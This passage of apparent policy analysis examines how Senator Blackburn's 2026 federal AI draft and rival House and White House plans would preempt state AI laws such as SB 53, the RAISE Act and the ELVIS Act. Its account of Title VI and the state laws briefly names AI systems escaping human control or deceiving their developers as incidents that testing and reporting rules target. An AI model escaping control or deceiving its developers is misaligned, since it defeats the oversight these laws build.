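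These are good arguments for one national rule, but Title XII would not create one, because its exception for existing laws preserves the patchwork that its supporters complain about. *Striking the Right Balance* warns that the ELVIS Act's "sweeping liability section" could deter people from making expressive works, and a filmmaker would still have to comply with it. Byte Back's advertisement would probably remain subject to different state laws too, because it is not an expressive work. The film studios' trade association, the MPA (2024), told senators that a federal replica law should preempt existing state laws as well, which Blackburn's draft would not do.

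Companies would gain some protection against new state claims over songs, films and games. People in states that had not yet acted would be worse off, particularly if the federal right proved too weak. Rothman identifies several weaknesses in the standalone bill that the March draft shares. An "authorized representative" could license someone's replica without that person knowing. A description of the intended uses might count as "reasonably specific" even if it was very broad. A studio could keep using a replica after the license expired, as long as it kept to the license's terms.

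Suppose a model's agent licensed her replica for "audiovisual works", and she later found it in a film she would never have agreed to make. After enactment, a state could not give her a new right to sue the studio over the film. It could still try to regulate the contract, for instance by requiring the model's own signature. The studio would argue that Congress had chosen to accept an agent's signature. The state would reply, as California could with AB 2602, that Title XII sets only minimum conditions for a valid license. That argument would be weaker for a signature rule than for AB 2602, because Title XII expressly allows a representative to sign.

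Blackburn could avoid this by making the federal right a minimum that states can exceed, as Title IV does for children's online safety. But studios and record labels would then lose the limit that Title XII now places on new state claims.

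## Would state safety laws for the most powerful AI models survive?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would very likely survive Blackburn's March draft. Both regulate developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In December 2025 Blackburn proposed to preempt state laws of this kind, but the March draft has no clause that would do so. It would put the same developers through a federal testing program, and they could take part while obeying both states' laws.

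### The clause Blackburn dropped

In the December summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, section 4 covered "catastrophic risk" from frontier models. Large developers would have had to adopt protocols for managing that risk, publish transparency reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would also have set up a channel for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. In exchange, the section would have preempted state laws "related to the regulation of frontier AI developers" in managing catastrophic risk.

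Under wording that broad, most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably have fallen, since both deal mainly with catastrophic risk.

Blackburn dropped the clause from the March draft, along with the duties that came with it. None of the 17 titles would require catastrophic-risk protocols, transparency reports on frontier models or regular reports to Homeland Security. Section 911 would have a federal standards center consult the Secretary of Homeland Security about a toolkit for cybersecurity incidents, but it would not require developers to report anything. Blackburn also dropped a plan to make companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, file yearly progress reports.

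Early commentary on the bill is therefore out of date on this point. Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, listed both the Homeland Security reports and the preemption of state frontier rules, which was accurate in January, when only the December summary existed. They also warned that companies that had invested in complying with state law might have to replace one set of rules with another. Under the March draft, a frontier developer would have to follow both sets. Two days after the March release, Barnes & Thornburg correctly described the federal testing program and called the draft's approach to preemption "largely permissive of state regulation". Latham & Watkins also mention no Homeland Security duty, but they leave out the testing program too.

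The December summary also helps to interpret section 1701, the March draft's savings clause. It already had one section that preempted state rules for frontier developers and another that exempted "generally applicable law" from preemption. If that phrase had included laws written specifically for AI, the exemption would have cancelled the preemption. This gives some support to the narrow reading, under which section 1701 does not protect AI-specific statutes.

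### Is there a documented reason for the change?

Blackburn does not seem to have explained why she dropped section 4. Her office's March summary lists the new titles without mentioning the omission. Axios compared the two versions when the draft came out and noted the full repeal of Section 230 and new provisions on "woke" AI and electricity costs, but did not mention frontier developers.

Roll Call noted that she opposes limiting state AI laws without a federal replacement. That may be why, when she removed the federal duties on catastrophic risk, she also removed the clause that preempted the state ones. It wouldn't explain why she removed the federal duties in the first place.

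The White House may have wanted lighter duties for developers, since it worked with Blackburn on the draft. But the administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, so it had little reason to ask her to remove the preemption clause. Without a statement from her or the White House, both explanations are guesses.

### What Title VI would require

Title VI comes almost word for word from the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The December summary already included the same testing program, so Title VI was not a replacement for section 4. Neither Title VI nor the original bill has a clause on state law.

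The program would cover AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Anyone who designed, produced, owned or substantially modified such a system for interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part, regardless of company size. The duty would begin as early as the first steps toward a training run.

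The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. The program would offer classified tests of how likely an AI system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as the system escaping human control, helping a foreign adversary build weapons or deceiving its developers. Expert testers would try to break through the system's safeguards as a sophisticated attacker might. On request, developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model responds).

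Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. "Deploy" means giving people access to the system outside the developer's custody, so it includes publishing a model's weights but not using the model inside the company.

This ban is limited, because a developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests. Title VI sets no safety standard, and it does not let the department block a system's release because of poor test results. It also does not define "participate", so it is unclear whether a developer could release a model while testing was still under way.

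### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on condition that legislators agree to amend it, and most of the amendments bring it closer to SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, nine days after Blackburn released her draft. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

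Both states use Title VI's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

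Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, they must send New York a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

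SB 53 requires similar frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also protects employees who report dangers. The two state laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties.

| | Title VI | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| To release a model | Take part in the federal program | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report; large developers also file an ownership statement |
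| Critical safety incident | No automatic duty to report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | No automatic duty to report | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### Could a developer obey both?

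If the draft became law, a developer could in most situations easily obey both Title VI and the state laws. For example, a large company with offices in San Francisco and New York that trained a new model could give the Department of Energy the weights, take part in the classified tests, publish its transparency report and file its ownership statement in New York. If the federal program delayed the release, that would not conflict with state law, because neither state requires a company to release anything.

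Secrecy is the most likely source of trouble. If the federal testers found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the department classified that finding, the company could not lawfully publish it. But New York lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The company would have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as secrecy allowed, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 allows similar redactions. The federal results also might not belong in New York's required summaries, which cover only assessments that the company carries out under its own framework.

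New York's redaction rule does not cover the incident reports that developers send privately to the state. Federal tests would rarely trigger a report, since a model that deceives its developer does not count as an incident if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behavior. A conflict could arise if the department told a developer, in a classified briefing, that someone had stolen its model's weights and that the theft had led to a death. New York would require a report within 72 hours, but federal secrecy rules might forbid it. If the developer could not file even the "short and plain statement" that New York asks for, federal law would prevail for that report, but the rest of the RAISE Act would stand.

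A developer's own promises could also cause a conflict. New York can penalize a large developer for breaking its published framework. Suppose a company had promised never to let an unreleased model's weights leave its servers, and the Department of Energy then requested them. Title VI would require the company to hand them over, and New York could fine it for doing so. The company could avoid this by adding an exception for federal testing to its framework, which New York allows if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the company wrote the promise and could change it without anyone's permission, a court would have little reason to strike down the state law.

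Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026, SB 315, which would add independent audits of large developers. The audits should not cause a conflict either, because Title VI encourages independent assessments where feasible.

### Could a state law obstruct the federal program?

A company that could obey both laws might still argue that the state rules hindered what Congress was trying to achieve. Section 1701 probably would not block that argument, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only AI and so are not "generally applicable" on the narrow reading.

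The company could argue that Congress had entrusted frontier safety to federal experts working in secret, and that developers would be less candid with those experts if state law made developers publish what they knew. This argument would be stronger if the program were voluntary, but Title VI would force developers to cooperate. New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law.

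The program's purpose makes obstruction harder to prove. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their bill that the program was meant to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needed to oversee AI. Blackburn left out that statement but kept the related tasks. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards and licensing. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

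States could keep their own rules while the department worked out federal ones. State incident reports might help the department, since New York's regulator may share its own with other government bodies. A temporary program that collects evidence for future rules is also a poor basis for arguing that Congress has already taken over the whole field of frontier safety.

A company would have a somewhat better argument against New York's ownership statement. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing the statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The company could argue that New York was blocking a model that had been through the federal program. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court held that a steamboat owner with a federal license could operate in New York waters despite a state-granted monopoly.

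But Title VI would forbid companies to deploy a model without taking part in the program, and taking part would not give them a license or any other right to deploy. The statement required by the RAISE Act consists mainly of a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it should not delay a release by much. Even if a court struck down the filing requirement, the act's rules on frameworks and incident reports could remain.

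By dropping section 4, Blackburn also made it harder to dismiss the state laws as duplicates of federal ones. New York's regulator may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter and developers send the state copies of their reports. The reports to Homeland Security described in the December summary might have qualified if Congress had not preempted the state's rules. Title VI contains no incident-reporting rules that New York could accept. If a court struck down SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the draft would impose no general duty on frontier developers to publish a safety framework or promptly report a critical incident.

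Title VI is more likely to threaten these laws indirectly. If the Secretary of Energy recommended a federal licensing system, Congress could adopt it and add the kind of preemption clause that Blackburn dropped. Congress could also act sooner by passing the House draft, the Great American AI Act, whose preemption clause would last three years.

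## How do rival federal plans treat state laws, and where does the draft stand now?

Blackburn's draft would mostly leave states free to regulate how companies develop AI, but two rival plans would stop them. The Trump administration put forward one, the White House Framework, on 20 March 2026. Two House members released the other, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Blackburn does not seem to have formally introduced her draft, and she leaves the Senate in January 2027 to become governor of Tennessee.

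| Plan | State laws that would fall | State laws that would survive | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's March draft | Laws that conflict with federal rules; new claims over replicas in expressive works | Most others | No end date |
| White House Framework | Rules on AI development; undue burdens on lawful AI use; penalties on developers for others' misuse | General laws, including those on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; rules on a state's own AI use | No end date given |
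| Great American AI Act | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | General laws; common-law remedies; rules on deployment and use | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk from frontier models | General laws; laws protecting minors; rules on companies and people using AI; rules on a state's own AI use | No end date in the sponsors' summary |

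### The White House Framework

The White House Framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, so it has no legal force and would still have to be drafted into legislation. The administration wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. It argued that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, as quoted by Latham & Watkins. A law that followed the framework would almost certainly override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because they regulate how developers assess and manage the risks of frontier models.

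The administration also wants to stop states from unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. New York City's bias-audit rule is an obvious target because employers there can read résumés by hand without an audit but need one before software can do the same job. Whether that burden is "undue" would depend on Congress's definition or, if it gave none, on the courts. Illinois's rules on AI in hiring would be safer because they are part of a general civil rights statute.

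States also could not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. This might threaten part of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets people sue distributors of voice-cloning tools. A distributor could argue that the act punishes it for what its customers did. Tennessee would answer that the act covers only tools whose main purpose is copying particular people, so the distributor is responsible for its own conduct.

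The Framework would protect fewer state laws on child safety than Trump's executive order seemed to promise. The order told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state child-safety laws. According to Latham & Watkins, the Framework preserves states' power to enforce "generally applicable laws", including those that protect children. A state's ban on child sexual abuse material would therefore still apply when someone made the material with AI. But Adam's Law, California's statute on chatbots and children, applies only to AI, so it might not qualify. Title V of Blackburn's draft would leave Adam's Law standing wherever it was at least as protective as the federal rules.

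A promise to preserve general law also protects people less if companies can deny that general law covers them. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that chatbot developers facing lawsuits over suicides argue that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service. They also deny owing users a duty of care under negligence law. If Congress preempted AI-specific statutes and a court then accepted those arguments, injured people could have no claim. Blackburn's draft reduces this risk because Title VII would create a federal claim and define every AI system as a product.

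The administration wants fewer federal rules and more preemption than Blackburn does. It asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to avoid "open-ended liability", which ArcaMax notes seems to contradict the duty of care she would impose on developers. It would accept a parent's word about a child's age, whereas Title V would require proof. It would also leave the courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, a question Title XV would settle against developers.

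*This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Blackburn's draft as setting a floor on child safety and the Framework as setting a ceiling. That is a fair summary of their aims, although the exception for general law would still leave states some room above the ceiling.

### The Great American AI Act

A 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is more balanced. It would impose federal safety duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

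Under Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), no state or city may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, so the ban covers existing laws as well as new ones. "Development" means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

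Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire federally licensed auditors to assess it. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger was imminent. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. California would lose control of the rules, but its attorney general, like those of other states, could opt in to receive safety reports and enforce the federal duties in court.

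Section 4 of Blackburn's December summary similarly paired federal duties on frontier developers with preemption of state duties. Her March draft still requires those developers to take part in federal testing but no longer preempts state frontier AI laws.

Both the preemption clause and the audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Section 121 would suspend state laws without repealing them, so California could presumably resume enforcing SB 53 once the clause expired. A state that wanted a new law on AI development would have to wait until then.

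### How much state law would the House draft suspend?

Trahan's office listed some of the state laws that the bipartisan draft would override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. They include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also override the part of California's AI Transparency Act that covers watermarks in AI-generated content. Blackburn's draft would probably leave all of these in force.

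The list might be too short. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would look at what a state law does, even if its wording mentions only deployment. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Supreme Court held that the ban was preempted because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training AI models by rewriting it as a condition for selling them.

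Bullock concludes that section 121 would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's automated-decision law, SB 26-189, and a Texas law that bans developing AI for certain harmful purposes. He is less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. These laws regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but an operator might have to change how it trains the model to comply. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper, by contrast, expects laws on companion chatbots to remain unaffected.

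Bullock seems too pessimistic about Colorado. Section 121 expressly preserves state laws on the "use" of AI systems, and Coloradans' rights to correct personal data or ask for human review arise when a company uses software to make a decision about them. A duty on developers to document their systems would be more vulnerable to preemption. Adam's Law might also survive only in part. Its requirements to check a user's age and turn off a chatbot's memory apply after release, but it also requires operators to assess a new chatbot's risks before release, which looks much more like regulating development.

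The exception for deployment covers activities "upon or after" a model's release, so it could save rules that Obernolte and Trahan meant to displace. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and California and New York could argue that this duty arises "upon" deployment. A developer would answer that the report is about risk assessments it carried out during development. The states' argument is serious, but the draft's stated purpose and the list from Trahan's office favor the developer.

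### Reactions and the narrower FRONTIER Act

The three-year limit did not satisfy opponents of preemption. Brad Carson, president of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The technology trade group NetChoice broadly supported the effort but objected to the audits. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to pass committee or the House.

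Bullock considers the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety. He argues that federal agencies can write detailed rules for auditors, while a state such as Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing program for technology companies based elsewhere. But he would reject the draft as written, mainly because it would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous. He would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk if they replaced only state rules on the same subject.

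The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the broader framework in their June draft. Section 9 would preempt state requirements for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting that address catastrophic risk from frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws Section 9 targets.

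Section 9 would also preserve laws protecting minors and rules on companies and people that use AI. Adam's Law and most or all of Colorado's law should therefore survive. California could probably keep AB 2013 too, since it covers summaries of training data, not catastrophic risk. But Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date for section 9. If the bill has none, California, New York and Illinois would lose fewer laws than under the June draft, but the loss might be permanent.

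In return, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger. The testing program in Blackburn's Title VI does not include this power.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no further action by early September.

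### The White House's offer in June

While House members were trading preemption for frontier safety rules, the White House offered senators a different deal, in which Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Stan (2026), citing Axios, reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that Blackburn was leading the effort to finish the text. Free speech groups objected.

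The offer was awkward for Blackburn, who had abandoned the compromise on a five-year moratorium a year earlier. This time Congress would have passed two of her main bills in return for a general block on state AI laws, which fit her view that federal protections should come before limits on the states. But the block would have been much broader than anything in her March draft. Unless the negotiators added exceptions, it could have suspended Adam's Law, which her draft would leave in force.

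Daniel Cochrane, a technology policy expert at the Institute for Family Studies, had predicted something similar in April. He told Mitchell that House leaders would probably try to strip the substance from Blackburn's draft in exchange for broad preemption and weak protections for children. He also thought the Kids Online Safety Act and the GUARD Act, the source of Title V, might pass both chambers if she separated them from the rest of the draft.

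No text of the June package seems to be public. Two of the bills went ahead without the three-year block. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version of the NO FAKES Act on 18 June, and the House passed its own child-safety package at the end of the month. The House package has a preemption clause much like the one in Blackburn's Title IV.

By September the negotiations over preemption had moved to frontier models. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were drafting a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear which state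 laws the bill would override. Cruz had cancelled a committee drafting session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

By then Trump was publicly dismissing the need for any such law. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Thune replied that Congress "has a job to do", but House leaders gave no sign of keeping members in Washington to work on AI. Two weeks later, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterm elections dealt with electricity costs.

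### The March draft in December 2026

Blackburn had expected her draft to advance further. In April she told Mitchell that it was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee", and hoped Congress would enact a framework by the fall. She would accept changes but insisted on the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act and on the GUARD Act. Mitchell writes that Blackburn "introduced" the bill on 18 March, but she had only released it for comment.

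As of early December, there is no sign that Blackburn has formally introduced the draft or published a full revised text, or that any committee has taken it up. The draft would have to go through the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Her office gave him a copy before the release, but Axios reported that his position was unclear after their fight over the moratorium. By September he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on a separate bill.

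Blackburn won the race for governor of Tennessee in November with 45.5 percent of the vote, against 43 percent for the Democrat Jerri Green, and takes office in January. Her replacement will hold the Senate seat until the November 2028 election, according to Skinner (2026), in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*. Governor Bill Lee will choose the replacement if Blackburn resigns before he leaves office. Otherwise she can appoint someone herself, which she wants to do, according to Rau (2026), in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate*. An ally in her old seat could introduce the draft, but a newly appointed senator would have much less influence over a 291-page bill that spans several committees' work. The frontier bill is also losing a sponsor, because Klobuchar won the race for governor of Minnesota.

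The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law will expire. This makes little formal difference to Blackburn's draft if she never introduced it. It matters more for the separate bills she built it from, because their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and committees would have to start over. The NO FAKES Act would lose its committee approval, and the House's child-safety package, which has passed one chamber, would need to pass that chamber again. The FRONTIER Act would also expire.

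Democrats will control both houses from January, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. She joined Blackburn in 2025 to defeat the moratorium. The parts of the draft with Democratic sponsors, such as the NO FAKES Act and the liability rules in Title VII, have the best chance of returning as separate bills. The annual audits for political bias and the ban on federal purchases of "woke" AI are much less likely to return.

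The new majority may still accept preemption. Trahan and Klobuchar have worked on bills that would override state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. However, a House Democratic commission on AI said Trahan's June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Bullock. Democrats are therefore more likely to accept a narrow trade like the FRONTIER Act than the Framework's broad limits on the states. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, which gives the White House considerable power to demand more preemption.

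## Do the exceptions defeat the aim of one federal rulebook?

Blackburn's draft would not give AI companies a single set of rules. A large chatbot company operating in California, Colorado, New York and Tennessee would probably still have to obey all ten of the main state statutes that apply to it, and it would also have to follow at least eight new sets of federal rules. The exceptions for states explain only a small part of this, because the draft has no clause overriding most of those statutes. The draft would do much more to give people in every state some minimum protection.

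### The law firms' argument

In a client alert dated 20 March 2026, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote that the draft's savings clause may leave substantial room for state laws on consumer protection, bias audits, transparency and algorithmic accountability, despite the draft's "stated goal of establishing one federal rulebook". The firm therefore advised companies to keep their state compliance programs.

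Barnes & Thornburg's assessment of how the text might work is cautious, and the law firm does not call the bill self-defeating. That conclusion would also require showing that section 1701 protects laws written specifically for AI, which is disputed, and that "one rulebook" was meant to exclude state additions. The firm relies partly on "early reaction" to the draft, and its list of surviving laws closely resembles the one Brenda Leong gave Duball at about the same time, so the two opinions may not be independent.

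Fox Rothschild reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the savings clause is "contrary to the expectation" that Trump's executive order created. The draft would preempt some state law but would not dismantle much of it, though other early descriptions could leave a reader expecting far more preemption. Latham & Watkins list "preempting state law" among the bill's broad implications, and *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aspires to Unify U.S. Tech Strategy* calls the bill a bid to "dismantle" the patchwork of state laws.

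Mondaq also carried an article by Loring and Ryan, of the law firm Jones Walker, which is easy to confuse with the Barnes & Thornburg alert. They wrote it in January about the December summary. Their main complaint, unlike the alert's, was the amount of federal regulation. They saw a gap between the proposal's "stated deregulatory purpose and its actual regulatory density".

Barnes & Thornburg's advice is sound whichever way courts read section 1701. A company that closed its Colorado compliance program the day the bill became law would be counting on winning a preemption case that it would probably lose.

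### A chatbot company in four states

Suppose a company offers a general assistant that millions of adults and teenagers use. It also offers a companion mode, an image generator and a voice feature, and sells its model to employers for screening job applicants. It trains the model itself, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and earns over $500 million a year. The table lists the main state statutes it would face, including some that take effect in 2027.

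| State | Statute | Main duty | If the draft became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 | Follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Stays |
| California | Adam's Law | Determine users' ages and protect minors | Stays, with little effect on the companion mode |
| California | AI Transparency Act | Embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio | Probably stays |
| California | AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training data | Probably stays |
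| California | SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Very likely stays |
| Colorado | Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act | Estimate users' ages | Stays |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Document the system for businesses that use it in decisions such as hiring | Probably stays |
| New York | 2025 law on AI companions | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users every three hours that the companion is not human | Stays |
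| New York | RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Very likely stays |
| Tennessee | ELVIS Act | Do not copy a person's voice without consent | Stays |

None of the ten laws would disappear. Only the ELVIS Act clearly needs an exception, and only for claims over expressive works such as songs and films. If Blackburn deleted every exception from the draft, no clause would expressly displace the other nine, except for any rule in them that conflicted with Title VII. The company could more easily argue that Congress had preempted them by implication, but it would still have to find a conflict. The exceptions therefore preserve less state law than the law firms' focus on section 1701 suggests.

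The company would also have to follow new federal rules, most of them on subjects that these states already regulate.

| Title | What the company would have to do | Related state law |
|---|---|---|
| I | Take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Negligence law |
| V | Verify every user's age, keep minors off the companion mode and give notices every 30 minutes | Chatbot laws in California, Colorado and New York |
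| VI | Take part in federal testing and hand over model weights on request | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| VII | Pay for harm caused by a defective system, whatever its terms of service say | Product liability law |
| XII | Avoid publishing unauthorized digital replicas | ELVIS Act |
| XIII | Answer copyright owners' subpoenas for training records | AB 2013 |
| XIV | Let users attach information about where content came from | AI Transparency Act |
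| XV | Stop relying on fair use to train on copyrighted work | None, because copyright is federal |

The duties would not all take effect at once. For example, the content rules in Title XIV would start two years after enactment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including design requirement*.

Three more titles might apply to the company. Title II would require publicly traded companies, and private ones the Labor Department chose to include, to report quarterly on layoffs and hiring linked to AI. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and anyone could sue to collect it for the Treasury. Title VIII would require political-bias audits if the Federal Trade Commission classified the company's hiring service as high-risk. Title XI's rules on power costs could apply if the company ran a data center drawing 20 megawatts or more.

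Title VIII would also require annual ethics training, but two law firms describe its scope differently. Fox Rothschild says every "covered entity" would have to train all its personnel, using a curriculum from the Commission. Barnes & Thornburg mentions only relevant staff at providers of high-risk systems. Under Fox Rothschild's reading, a company might have to run the training even if it never needed an audit.

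So the company would still face the same ten main state statutes, plus eight to eleven federal titles. This count is crude because it treats all duties alike, and the audits and risk assessments under Adam's Law will take far more work than a summary of training data. It also leaves out the common law of all four states, which would remain. But no reasonable weighting of the duties would make the company's total smaller.

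Broader preemption might not give this company one rulebook either. The House's Great American AI Act would suspend at least four of the ten statutes in whole or in part, but most of the company's duties toward children and other users would remain.

A ten-person start-up that built a companion app on someone else's model would avoid SB 53, the RAISE Act and probably Title VI. It would still face the four chatbot laws in California, Colorado and New York, along with Title V, which has no exemption for small companies. Because Title V would bar it from admitting minors anywhere, the start-up would avoid nearly all of Adam's Law but lose its teenage customers.

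### Would common minimum rules still reduce variation?

Even if states can exceed them, federal minimum rules make the country more uniform where they are stricter than most state laws. They remove the differences among states with weaker rules, but states with stricter rules can still differ from one another.

Under Title V, for example, California and New York could keep their own rules, but a company would not need separate versions of its AI companion to satisfy them. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human, and some states require none. If the company displayed the federal notice every 30 minutes, it could probably use the same notice everywhere. It could also use one strict age-verification system in all 50 states.

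That uniformity could be temporary, because section 505(e) would let New York later require a notice every ten minutes. The company would then have to show the notice more often, either to New Yorkers alone or to everyone.

Other titles would do little to reduce variation, because they set no minimum on the points where states differ. California and New York, for example, would keep their different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, because Title VI sets none. Title I could make state practice more uniform if the Commission wrote detailed safeguards for chatbots, but Blackburn gave it no deadline.

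The company's lawyers would also have to classify each product twice, because California and the draft define chatbots differently. According to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, California's SB 243 excludes many customer service bots and business tools. Section 2 of the draft excludes a chatbot only if it is limited to contextualized replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. An office assistant that could answer questions on any subject might be exempt in California but fall under Title I.

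How much a floor helps a company also depends on what the company does now. If it tailors its product to each state, it could retire several versions under common minimum rules. If it already follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, it gains nothing from a weaker federal rule, and a stronger one adds work.

### Blackburn's defense

Blackburn defended the draft in her April article mainly as a way to protect people. She wrote that Americans who board a plane, buy a coffee pot or visit a theme park can count on the company having a duty to keep them safe, and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. She pointed to recent verdicts against social media companies in California and New Mexico. She did not discuss which laws states could keep or how the exceptions fit with one federal rulebook.

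Her examples make a good case for a duty of care but a poor one for a single rulebook. States and cities inspect the restaurants she cites, and states handle most regulation of theme park rides. Customers can expect a safe meal in every state even though health codes differ. Congress could likewise require chatbot developers to take reasonable care and still let California require audits.

In her interview with Mitchell, she called the draft a "starting point", which is a fair answer to complaints about loose drafting. But the two bills she insisted on keeping, the Kids Online Safety Act and the GUARD Act, both allow states to go further, and she did not similarly insist on uniformity.

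The draft would create a set of federal rules that applies everywhere, with state law on top, and perhaps that is what Senator Marsha Blackburn means by "one rulebook". But her office promised more when it released the text, saying that federal standards would "solve the patchwork of state laws", and the four-state company would still face that patchwork.

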